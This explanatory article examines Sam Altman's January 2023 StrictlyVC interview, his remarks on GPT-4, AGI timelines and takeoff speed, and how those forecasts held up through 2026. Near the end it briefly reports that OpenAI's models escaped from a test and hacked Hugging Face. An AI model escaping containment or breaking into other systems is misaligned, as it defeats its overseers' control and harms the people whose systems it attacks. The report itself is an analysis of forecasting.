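# Sam Altman's January 2023 StrictlyVC interview: what he said about GPT-4, AGI and the worst case, and how it held up

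## The interview of 12 January 2023

On the evening of 12 January 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence (AI) company OpenAI, gave an interview on stage in San Francisco to the journalist Connie Loizos. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, six weeks earlier. People were still discussing three of Altman's answers long afterwards. He said people were "begging to be disappointed" by GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he thought the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, would begin soon and happen slowly. He also said the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us".

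Loizos founded StrictlyVC, which describes itself as a daily newsletter on venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies, with a series of live events. The listing for *StrictlyVC INSIDER "Ringing in 2023" Evening* says it ran from five to nine at 415 Mission Street, the Salesforce Tower. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a feature in the business magazine Fortune, describes a standing-room-only crowd of investors, technology workers and journalists on the 46th floor, all hoping for gossip about ChatGPT or OpenAI's fundraising. Altman, whom Kahn calls an entrepreneur and not an AI researcher, was 37. He had dropped out of Stanford to start a location-sharing company called Loopt, then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, and became OpenAI's chief executive in May 2019.

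### OpenAI and its models in January 2023

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a very large neural network (a program loosely modelled on the connections in a brain) that has learned from enormous amounts of human writing how likely any word is to follow the words before it. This is enough for it to translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. The number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network, is a rough measure of a model's size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. The version of ChatGPT released to the public in November 2022 ran on a successor, GPT-3.5, as Tech Monitor noted in its report of the interview. OpenAI had finished training the next model, GPT-4, by August 2022 but did not release it until 14 March 2023, so almost nobody in the room on the night of the interview had seen it.

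AGI is a goal rather than a product, and there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI says its purpose is to build it. Some computer scientists think the idea is empty; Ben Recht of Berkeley told Kahn that AGI is "just silly". People who take it seriously argue about its timeline and takeoff. The timeline is the time left until AGI arrives, or until the period of rapid change it sets off. The takeoff is the growth in AI ability from the first AGI to far stronger systems. It is called slow if it takes years and fast if it takes days or months.

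OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later added a "capped-profit" commercial arm, which limited investors' returns. Kahn, who saw internal documents, reports that the company projected revenue of just under $30 million and a net loss of $544.5 million for 2022. Even so, when employees and other early holders were selling shares that January at a reported valuation of $29 billion, the sale was heavily oversubscribed. On 23 January, eleven days after the interview, OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft. Kahn puts it at up to $10 billion, which would bring Microsoft's total to $13 billion and entitle it to three quarters of OpenAI's profits until it had earned that sum back.

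### The three exchanges

Loizos asked whether GPT-4 would come out in the first quarter or the first half of the year. Altman would not give a date, and said OpenAI would release it when the company was confident it could do so safely. She then brought up a chart circulating on Twitter that compared GPT-3.5 with what people expected of GPT-4. Altman said the chart was wrong, complained about the rumours, and predicted that people would be disappointed.

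In the second exchange, an audience member asked Altman for his best and worst cases for AI. Altman said the best case was so good that he found it hard to imagine, and he described the worst case as "lights out". He added that his shorter-term worry was "accidental misuse", meaning a powerful system causing serious harm in someone's hands.

Loizos's third question was how far away AGI was. She said that Alfred Lin had told her to ask it and had predicted that Altman would probably tell her "sooner than you thought". Loizos said those words, passing on Lin's guess, though summaries often attribute them to Altman. Lin is a partner at Sequoia Capital, one of the venture firms that bought into OpenAI in 2021. Altman gave no year. He said the question got harder as AGI got closer, because the transition would be blurry, and that he expected and hoped for short timelines with a slow takeoff. The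 Decoder's *Microsoft not to get exclusive rights to OpenAIs models* reported this at the time as a refusal to comment specifically on AGI.

### Which record to trust

StrictlyVC filmed the conversation and posted it in two parts. According to the company's description, which survives in Lifeboat Foundation's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part one*, the first part covers Altman's investments, especially the fusion company Helion Energy. The second is about AI and contains all three exchanges. Lifeboat Foundation's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)* (2023) reposted the second video's description on 18 January, so the video was online within six days of the event.

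Two transcripts of the second part are in circulation. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long argued about the dangers of AI. Its compiler took an automatic transcript, tidied the sentences, added speakers' names, and left out passages that had little to do with safety. Hello AI Forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) is the raw output of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software. It covers the whole second part, including hesitations, but it has no speaker labels and garbles names (ChatGPT is sometimes "ChachiPT"). Its heading is dated 19 January, a week after the event.

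The differences between the LessWrong and Whisper transcripts are mostly trivial, but a few affect who said what. In the LessWrong transcript's exchange about the chart, Loizos says "I saw that thing on Twitter", and Altman then moves on to the rumours. In the Whisper text, the same words are followed by "Did you? Was that accurate? No." This makes much more sense if Altman had seen the chart and Loizos was asking him about it. The LessWrong version probably attributes the line to the wrong person, and it omits Altman's denial.

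Whisper's transcript has the opposite problem. It renders the remark about Lin as "He said Sam I'll probably tell you sooner than you thought" and puts Altman's answer in the same paragraph, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the phrase for Altman's.

Newspaper and magazine quotations are less reliable than either. Both transcripts have Altman saying "the bad case". Kahn printed "the worst case", and Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both…*, repeated it from Kahn a day later. The change is small but alters the meaning, because a worst case is the far end of a range of outcomes, while Altman was contrasting a bad case with a good one. Futurism reported that Altman called a viral claim about GPT-4's size "complete bullshit", where the Whisper transcript has only "No". The phrase may still be genuine, because both transcripts derive from speech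 recognition, which can drop words, so they are not independent evidence.

The video is more authoritative than either transcript. Of the two transcripts, the Whisper one is better for exact wording, and the LessWrong one is better for identifying who is speaking, as long as the attribution makes sense.

### Altman's own forecasting

Loizos opened the AI half of the evening by recalling an earlier StrictlyVC interview with Altman, which she said had taken place three years before. It was probably a little earlier, because she also placed it just before OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which dates from July 2019, and Altman had only become chief executive that May. StrictlyVC's blurb for the earlier talk, in Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman in conversation with StrictlyVC* (2023), mentions criticisms that the "young outfit" was facing. Loizos admitted that the audience had found Altman's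 claims "hyperbolic", when he had been "dead serious". An audience member later said that he too had been highly sceptical at the time, and that Altman had put him on notice.

She also read back a remark from 2019, when Altman said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed at the time. In 2023 Altman replied that "in some sense that's what's happening". He said OpenAI had built a system it could not work out how to make money from, then let outside programmers connect their own software to it, and those programmers had found the uses.

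That is a generous reading of the promise, since it was people who found the business, not the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Kahn that the company had no idea writing code would be one of GPT-3's most popular uses until it saw customers doing it. Altman partly conceded this, saying that it was "not quite" a matter of asking the system and getting an answer. There was no generally intelligent system to ask yet, so the 2019 promise did not really apply yet.

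When an audience member asked what reaction he had expected to ChatGPT, Altman said about "one order of magnitude less of everything", meaning a tenth of the hype and a tenth of the users. The introduction to a later talk, Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), credits ChatGPT with 100 million active users two months after launch. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an AI Arms Race*, the programmer Simon Willison doubted that number and preferred a press report of more than 30 million, which came from people with knowledge of the figures. Depending on the count, Altman had expected roughly three to ten million users.

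He gave that estimate from memory after the event, and people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. A betting pool among OpenAI staff offers somewhat better evidence. Willison (2023) quotes an account in The Atlantic of the pool, in which staff guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, which was too low by a factor of at least ten, since the chatbot passed a million users in five days. If Altman really did expect a tenth of what happened, he was about as optimistic as anyone in the pool.

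They all had reasons to guess so low. A model much like ChatGPT's had been open to outside programmers for about ten months, by Altman's estimate, and nobody had turned it into a popular chatbot, although OpenAI kept urging them to. Early testers of ChatGPT were lukewarm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that they weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. OpenAI came close to dropping the project. Altman was right when he posted on launch day that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal", but he badly underestimated how fast that would happen. In the same thread, which Willison (2025) reproduces, he called the release an early demo with a lot of limitations.

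Altman told Loizos that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT should have been predictable, and that he wanted to think more about why he had been "miscalibrated". He was using the word loosely, to mean that he had been far off. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, and a well-calibrated forecaster's 70 per cent predictions come true about 70 per cent of the time, so one surprise can't show that someone lacks it. Altman had misjudged how the public would receive a new model, and a few minutes later he made the same kind of forecast about GPT-4.

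Altman also said, when asked, that he would have preferred less hype. He described systems like ChatGPT as "impressive but not robust", saying that they look ready for the world in a first demonstration but that their weaknesses are plain after a hundred uses. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had already banned answers written with ChatGPT because so many were plausible but wrong. Altman thought the flaws would go away, though, and that critics who dismissed the technology because of them were making the opposite mistake from those who overhyped it.

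### What he stood to gain, and what he could not say

Altman was discussing his own company's products in front of investors, while its shares were on sale and days before a very large deal with Microsoft became public. Talk of AGI arriving soon helps a valuation, and playing down GPT-4 makes its launch easier. Kahn describes him as both the architect of OpenAI's soaring price and its "buzzkiller-in-chief", and Futurism wondered whether he was shrewdly lowering expectations to head off controversy. Either motive is possible, but neither shows whether he was right.

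He also knew much that his audience did not. When Loizos asked about reports that Microsoft would put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Office software, he said, "You know I can't comment on that." He did not say what GPT-4 could do, although, according to Kahn, testers were already using it out of public view.

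## The GPT-4 rumours and the reception of March 2023

When Loizos asked about the chart, Altman called the GPT-4 rumour mill "a ridiculous thing". He said he didn't know where it came from and wondered why people didn't have better things to speculate about. He admitted it was sort of fun, but it had been going on for six months at the same volume. People were "begging to be disappointed", he said, and they would be, because they more or less expected "an actual AGI" and OpenAI didn't have one. In Hello AI Forum's Whisper transcript, he finishes with "yeah we're gonna disappoint those people".

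Press quotations tend to leave out that last line, which limits the disappointment to "those people", the ones expecting AGI. Without it, Altman seems to be predicting that GPT-4 would disappoint everybody. The Verge's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4* (2023) ends the quotation a few words earlier, at "what's expected of us", as does Kahn (2023) in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says…*, a Fortune article on the model's launch. Loizos (2023) took the narrower meaning in *That Microsoft deal isn't exclusive, video is coming, and more*, her own report of the evening for TechCrunch. Tech Newsday's *Altman says people are expecting too much from GPT-4* (2023) had Altman saying that GPT-4 would be no significant leap from GPT-3, but nothing like that is in the Whisper transcript.

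### Where the 100 trillion came from

The chart came in several versions, all showing a small GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, next to a much larger GPT-4 with 100 trillion, about 570 times as many. Two of the images had five million views between them, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reproduces a post from 11 January, the day before the interview, by Twitter user Simon Høiberg, who promised that GPT-4 would "make ChatGPT look like a toy". Loizos may have seen that post or a similar one.

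That newsletter's writer had helped to start the rumour, and traced it to *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (Knight, 2021), a Wired article about Cerebras, a startup that makes very large computer chips. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Knight, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters", and added that it wouldn't be ready for several years. Feldman had a commercial interest in models of that size, because Cerebras had just announced a cluster of chips that it said could run a network of 120 trillion parameters, when the largest existing networks had about one trillion. In September 2021 the newsletter's writer stated Feldman's remark as fact in a headline, and the article drew 100,000 views.

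Altman denied the figure soon afterwards in an online question session but asked the audience not to publish what he said. His remarks leaked anyway, though the newsletter's writer did not publish a correction until April 2022. So when Altman told Loizos that he didn't know where the rumours came from, he either wasn't thinking of this one or had forgotten it. Knight names Altman as an investor in Cerebras and quotes him a few lines below Feldman.

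Altman was probably blunter on stage than the "No" in the Whisper transcript. The Verge quotes him as saying "complete bullshit", and Futurism, which reported the same words and links to The Verge's article, probably took them from there. Hello AI Forum also posted a Japanese version made with Whisper, in which the reply is something like "completely wrong". This suggests that the English transcript is missing a few words and that The Verge probably has the quote right.

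OpenAI never published GPT-4's parameter count. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds it, along with the hardware, the computing power and the make-up of the training data, on grounds of competition and safety. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated the count at more than one trillion, with only some of the parameters in use at any moment. If the true figure was close to that, GPT-4 was several times bigger than GPT-3 and the rumour was too high by a factor of nearly a hundred. Size was also a poor guide to performance. The Decoder pointed out that smaller models trained on more data were performing well, and that Altman had hinted in 2021 that GPT-4's gains would come from efficiency and better data.

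### What Altman already knew

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, five months before the interview. That month, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document released with the model, the company began recruiting outside experts to probe it for faults. More than 50 eventually took part. Before training ended, OpenAI's engineers had also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would guess the next piece of text. They did this by fitting a curve to the results of much smaller models, some trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

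Altman could already use GPT-4, so he was predicting how other people would react to it, not how good it was. He had just misjudged the reaction to ChatGPT.

Altman also previewed GPT-4 for members of Congress at an off-the-record breakfast in January, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). This was probably during the trip covered by Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023), which reports that he was in Washington in the last full week of the month and told policymakers that OpenAI was on the path to creating AGI. That doesn't contradict what he had told the investors in San Francisco, since being on the path to AGI is different from having built it. But his own company did a lot to encourage the expectation he was complaining about.

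### How people received it

OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and businesses on 14 March 2023. In his own announcement, Altman posted that the model was "still flawed, still limited", and that it seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it, much as he had told the StrictlyVC audience about ChatGPT.

The company's test results were less modest. The one everybody repeated was a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, where OpenAI placed GPT-4 in the top 10 per cent of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10 per cent. The full list of results in OpenAI's technical report is more uneven:

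| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, simulated | 298 out of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 out of 400 (about 10th percentile) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 163 (about 88th percentile) | 149 (about 40th percentile) |
| AP Calculus BC, a school-leaver's exam | 4 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 30 out of 150 | 36 out of 150 |
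| Codeforces, competitive programming | rating of 392 (below 5th percentile) | rating of 260 (below 5th percentile) |

GPT-4 was far ahead of its predecessor on law and calculus, no better on English literature, and slightly worse on one mathematics contest. Exams are an odd way to judge a chatbot, but the report also has a more direct comparison. OpenAI had both models answer 5,214 prompts that users had sent in, then asked people which answer the user would have wanted, without telling them which model wrote which. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2 per cent of the prompts. Two equally good models would have split the prompts evenly, so GPT-4 was clearly better, but the judges did not prefer it on roughly three prompts in ten. OpenAI had also filtered out very short and sensitive prompts, so the sample wasn't quite ordinary use.

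Kahn was impressed but had reservations. He watched GPT-4 summarise an article using only words that began with G, and calculate a couple's tax from a passage of the US tax code in about a second, though he didn't check the result. OpenAI told him the model was 40 per cent more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers, but it still made things up. Aaron Kalb of the software company Alation told him it was probably unsuitable for questions whose answers the user didn't already know and couldn't check.

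Among researchers, the most enthusiastic response came from Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues (2023) described testing an early version of GPT-4 for months on problems from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology. They concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI. They mostly invented their own problems, so that the model could not have memorised the answers, and judged the results themselves. They admitted that this approach was subjective and might not meet the usual standards of scientific evaluation. Outsiders could not repeat the work exactly because OpenAI released a different version of the model.

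Other researchers were annoyed by how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4, though their disappointment was with the company rather than the model. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, said the 98-page paper introducing GPT-4 disclosed nothing about the contents of its training set, and suggested that OpenAI could no longer be called open. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the company withheld details mainly because of competition, and that safety would become a reason later as models grew more capable.

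On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) described the letter as a response to GPT-4's release. BigDATAwire (2023) counted 1,200 signatories and quoted Altman's reply. He said an earlier draft had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, which was "sort of silly". He also said OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out entirely.

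### The bar exam, marked again

GPT-4's bar exam result was weaker than it looked. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) accepted the score of 298 for the sake of argument and examined the group OpenAI had compared it with. The 90th percentile figure seems to come from a comparison with people who took the February exam in Illinois. Most first-time candidates take the exam in July, and the February group includes many people retaking it after failing in July, so it is easier to beat.

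Martínez put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of a July group overall and at about the 48th on the essays. Using national data and some conservative statistical assumptions, he estimated that it would rank at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates, and at the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, the ones a client might hire, he estimated that it would rank around the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

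Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the essays were graded, so 298 may be too high. GPT-3.5's 213 was still a clear fail. The improvement between the two models was real, and a pass is a remarkable result for a program not trained specifically for the exam. But Martínez discredited the claim that GPT-4 outperformed nine out of ten aspiring lawyers, which had greatly helped the model's reputation in its first week, before anyone had checked it.

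### Was the forecast right?

If Altman meant that the public would be disappointed, he was mostly wrong. No good survey compares how people felt about GPT-4 with what they had expected, so this can't be settled exactly. But judges preferred it to GPT-3.5 by a wide margin, Microsoft's researchers saw the beginnings of AGI in it, and more than a thousand people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause on anything stronger. The letter is weaker evidence than it seems, because its signatories were worried about where the technology was going and could have thought GPT-4 itself mediocre. Even so, it is hard to find much sign of the general disappointment that Altman seems to predict in the shortened quotation.

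The fuller version of the quotation supports the narrower forecast, that people expecting an actual AGI would be disappointed. That forecast came true, but it could hardly have failed, because Altman had GPT-4 and knew that it wasn't an AGI by his own understanding of the word. He could really only have been wrong if those people had lowered their hopes before March, or had looked at GPT-4 and decided that it was an AGI after all. Bubeck and colleagues came some way towards deciding that, but they qualified the claim heavily with the words "early" and "incomplete".

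It is also unclear how many people expected GPT-4 to be an AGI. Høiberg's post promised something "absolutely mindblowing" and a very large number of parameters, but didn't mention AGI. Someone who believed the chart might have been thrilled or disappointed by GPT-4 without expecting an AGI. Altman described the hype as a demand for AGI, which was the expectation GPT-4 was least likely to meet.

Altman's prediction that people would be disappointed may also have made them less so. Kahn wrote that Altman had felt it necessary to tamp down expectations, and Sutskever joined in on 20 January by posting a parody of the chart. If they succeeded, some people who would have been disappointed in March were pleasantly surprised instead, which makes the forecast look less accurate. This effect can't be measured. People who follow AI news closely were the most likely to have heard the warning. The millions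 who had first tried ChatGPT over the winter had probably never heard of the chart and judged GPT-4 against ChatGPT.

### The promise to "sit on it"

Just before the exchange about the chart, Altman said OpenAI would release its technology "much more slowly than people would like" and "sit on it for much longer". He said he understood that people wanted "the shiny toy", but thought they would eventually be happy with the company's approach. The Decoder remarked at the time that this didn't sound like a fast launch for GPT-4, "at least not in full".

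Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot, on 7 February, 26 days after the interview. On 14 March, 61 days after the interview, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on it all along. The Decoder's qualification held up, since OpenAI made GPT-4's ability to read images available only to users of one partner, Be My Eyes, an app for blind people. But anyone who left the Salesforce Tower expecting a long wait had been misled, and Altman, who had refused to discuss Bing that evening, almost certainly knew it.

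Altman looks better if the wait is counted from August 2022. OpenAI then had a finished model for seven months while rivals were catching up, and spent the time testing it and making it refuse dangerous requests. It is unclear how much of the delay was restraint. Ryan Lowe, who helped to lead OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that the company spent about six months making the model both safer and easier to use, partly with feedback from ChatGPT's users. Any company would have had to make the model easier to use before selling it. OpenAI also dates its internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March, four days before release, although it had tested similar versions earlier.

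For the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching the model might affect the risk of a race between AI laboratories. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter publicity campaign. OpenAI did not wait the six months. It is unknown whether the prediction about publicity influenced Altman's efforts to play the model down in January.

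The promise is hard to judge because it depends on which people Altman had in mind. Customers would have liked GPT-4 sooner, while the signatories of the pause letter thought the whole industry, including OpenAI, was moving too fast. He also gave no length of time, so almost any gap between training and release would have fit what he said.

### Altman's later verdicts, and GPT-5

A year later, Altman was harder on GPT-4 than most of its critics. In January 2024 he told Bill Gates that it could reason "in only extremely limited ways", as quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had just praised it, "I think it kind of sucks". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*, found the words surprising. Altman explained that OpenAI's job was to live a few years in the future, and that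 today's tools would look bad from there. That spring, in a talk published by Stanford eCorner, he called GPT-4 the dumbest model his audience would ever have to use again. These remarks don't support his January 2023 forecast, because he was comparing GPT-4 with models still to come. Quartz noted that he used Fridman's question to talk about his excitement for GPT-5.

Altman had played GPT-4 down in January 2023, but he promoted GPT-5 heavily when it arrived in August 2025. He posted a picture of the Death Star from Star Wars the night before the launch, and at the launch he compared the model to having an expert with a doctorate in any subject on hand. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* (2025) judged GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing, but many users hated it and the company faced a backlash within days. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "totally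 screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). Much of the anger arose because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model that some users were attached to, and because the software that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer each question had broken down on the first day. The backlash is therefore weak evidence that he should have played GPT-5 down as well.

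## How soon AGI would come

Alfred Lin, not Altman, came up with the phrase "sooner than you thought". Both transcripts spell the surname "Lynn", and *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* puts a question mark after it, but there is little doubt that he was the Sequoia Capital partner. Stanford eCorner's *Developing a Founder's Mindset* (2022), from two months before the event, says Lin co-led the firm's early-stage investing in the United States and Europe. Wikipedia lists an interview with him that Loizos published on 13 January 2023, the day after she spoke to Altman. Lin's firm owned part of OpenAI, and his guess that its chief executive would sound optimistic was likely to be right.

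Altman expected the transition to AGI to be "much blurrier" and more gradual than people think, and he said people would have "hugely different opinions" about when to "declare victory". He sorted the possible futures by how long it would take until "the AGI takeoff era begins" and how fast the takeoff would be. He expected and hoped for a short timeline and a slow takeoff, which he also thought was the safest combination.

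Altman's forecast deserves some extra suspicion because it matched both his hopes and his company's business plan, and it had no numbers in it. He had been more specific about fusion a few minutes earlier, when someone in the audience asked when a commercial plant would produce electricity economically. He said "by like 2028", given good luck with regulators, with a really great demonstration well before that. He also had money in fusion, so he wasn't neutral, but at the end of 2028 anyone will be able to check whether a plant is feeding the grid. He had refused that evening to give dates for GPT-4 or an OpenAI video model, so he may have been more guarded about his own company's work.

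### Why a short timeline might be safer

Altman's two distinctions make a two-by-two matrix. The years below are invented, since he gave none.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Takeoff begins in 2028, and AI is far beyond people in every field by 2036 | Takeoff begins in January 2028, and AI is far beyond people by that April |
| **Long timeline** | Takeoff begins in 2055, and AI is far beyond people by 2065 | Takeoff begins in January 2055, and AI is far beyond people three weeks later |

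A slow takeoff would be safer because people would have years to notice problems and fix them. The reason a short timeline would be safer is much less obvious, and some readers of the LessWrong transcript were puzzled. One commenter could understand calling a short timeline "better", because cures and wealth would come sooner, but not "safer". The commenter guessed that Altman might be afraid of China overtaking the United States during a long wait.

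OpenAI gave other reasons in its February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Many people at the company favoured the same corner of the matrix as Altman because they thought a short timeline would make coordination easier and leave less of a "compute overhang", computing power that exists when AGI arrives but that nobody has yet used for it.

Suppose one copy of the first AGI needs 1,000 chips and the leading lab has 10,000, so the lab can run ten copies. If the same discovery came ten years later, and the computing power a lab can afford had doubled every two years, the lab could run 320 copies on the first day. If those copies could do AI research, progress could be very fast, because the hardware would already exist. In the earlier case, someone would have to make more chips first, which takes time.

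This example assumes that research stands still while chips improve. If AGI takes another ten years because it needs ten more years of research, labs will probably use the new chips as they arrive, and much less unused computing power will build up. So the overhang argument is a decent argument against pausing but a weaker one for hurrying. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that defends Altman's combination, argues against a pause on the grounds that a ban on large training runs would directly increase the overhang.

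A short timeline leaves less time for safety work before AGI arrives, and the essay concedes that this could outweigh everything gained from a slower takeoff. The argument for accepting this is that a year during the takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so it makes sense to trade one for the other. OpenAI wrote in its post that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which fits Altman's view that capability and alignment work are nearly the same thing. The argument is plausible for faults that only appear in powerful systems, but less so for laws and treaties, which take years to negotiate however good the models are.

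The point about coordination has held up poorly. OpenAI presumably reasoned that only a few labs were near the front in early 2023, and that a few labs can agree more easily than many. But ChatGPT had already drawn more companies into the race, and OpenAI's own forecasters expected a quick release of GPT-4 to make the race worse.

Altman later raised money for making more AI chips, and critics asked why someone worried about a glut of computing power would want to add to the supply. Some suspected that he had come up with the overhang argument to justify what he wanted to do anyway. A defender can answer that an overhang consists of unused chips, so chips that a lab puts to work immediately don't add to it. That answers the charge that he was adding to an overhang, but more chips also give an AI that can do research more hardware to use, so it is hard to see how they would slow a takeoff.

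The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* is sceptical of OpenAI's whole document. It opens with an imaginary ExxonMobil promising that someday, when climate change becomes a real threat, it will do everything environmentalists want.

### "Blurry" and disputed

Altman was right that people would disagree about when AGI had arrived, and he has supplied a good deal of the disagreement himself.

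In December 2024 Altman told a New York Times conference that OpenAI would reach AGI "sooner than most people in the world think" and that it would "matter much less". He expected a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as Alex Heath reported for The Verge. He therefore said something close to the words that summaries attribute to him, but nearly two years after the interview.

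In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". Futurism pointed out how well this claim suited a company that needed ever more money and computing power. That June he went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, writing that "the takeoff has started".

Early in 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". The Verge reported both remarks in a short item, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he didn't think "we are anywhere close", according to *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*, a web digest of Altman's interviews.

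Altman then started talking about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves so quickly that people can no longer understand or control it. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). A few days earlier OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported an expert's view that the break-in didn't prove Altman's claim.

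In August Altman told Time magazine that he expected OpenAI to declare internally by December that it had achieved AGI, according to *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) in Latent Space, a newsletter that normally avoids the subject because it is "so ill defined and unaccountable". In his most recent statement, on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z on 6 December, he said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*), although in July he had said we were already in it.

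Altman's prediction that people would disagree was safe, because there was no agreed test for AGI in January 2023. By that spring, Microsoft's researchers were already seeing "sparks" of it in GPT-4. His prediction that the transition would be blurry was riskier, because one model could have clearly fallen short of AGI and the next clearly reached it. It would count against him if most experts, including those with nothing to sell, agreed on a single release as the first AGI and still agreed a few years later, but nothing like that has happened.

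### "Short"

Altman never said how short a short timeline was. If ten years is a fair reading, he has until January 2033.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 per cent and provisionally estimated it at 65 per cent, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. Hassabis sets a demanding standard for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

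The researcher Ege Erdil expects AGI to take longer. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040, seventeen years after the interview.

These forecasts are closer than their dates suggest because they are about different things. Someone could consistently expect both Legg's minimal AGI in 2027 and Erdil's full automation in 2040. Legg and Hassabis, like Altman, have a commercial interest in short timelines. Still, two of the three put AGI well within ten years of the interview, and Erdil thinks there is a real chance of something much stronger than AGI by then.

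In the interview, Altman was talking about the time until the takeoff era began, not the time until AGI itself. In June 2025 he announced that the takeoff had started, so by his own account the wait would have been about two and a half years. That claim is open to dispute, and it fits oddly with his later admission that AGI needed more breakthroughs, since it would mean the takeoff began before AGI existed.

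His more specific predictions are easier to check. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights", and it did. Around the start of December, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese account of the a16z podcast. He also expected that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

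Altman's predicted dates for AGI have not become more definite as it has supposedly come closer. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 he said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that could do things people can't. On the December 2026 podcast he said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. This is at least consistent with what he told Loizos, that he found the question harder as AGI got closer.

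The prediction that AGI would come soon will be wrong if AI in 2033 still cannot do most intellectual work without people supplying the judgement. If new models barely improve on old ones for a few years before then, that would be an early warning.

### "Slow"

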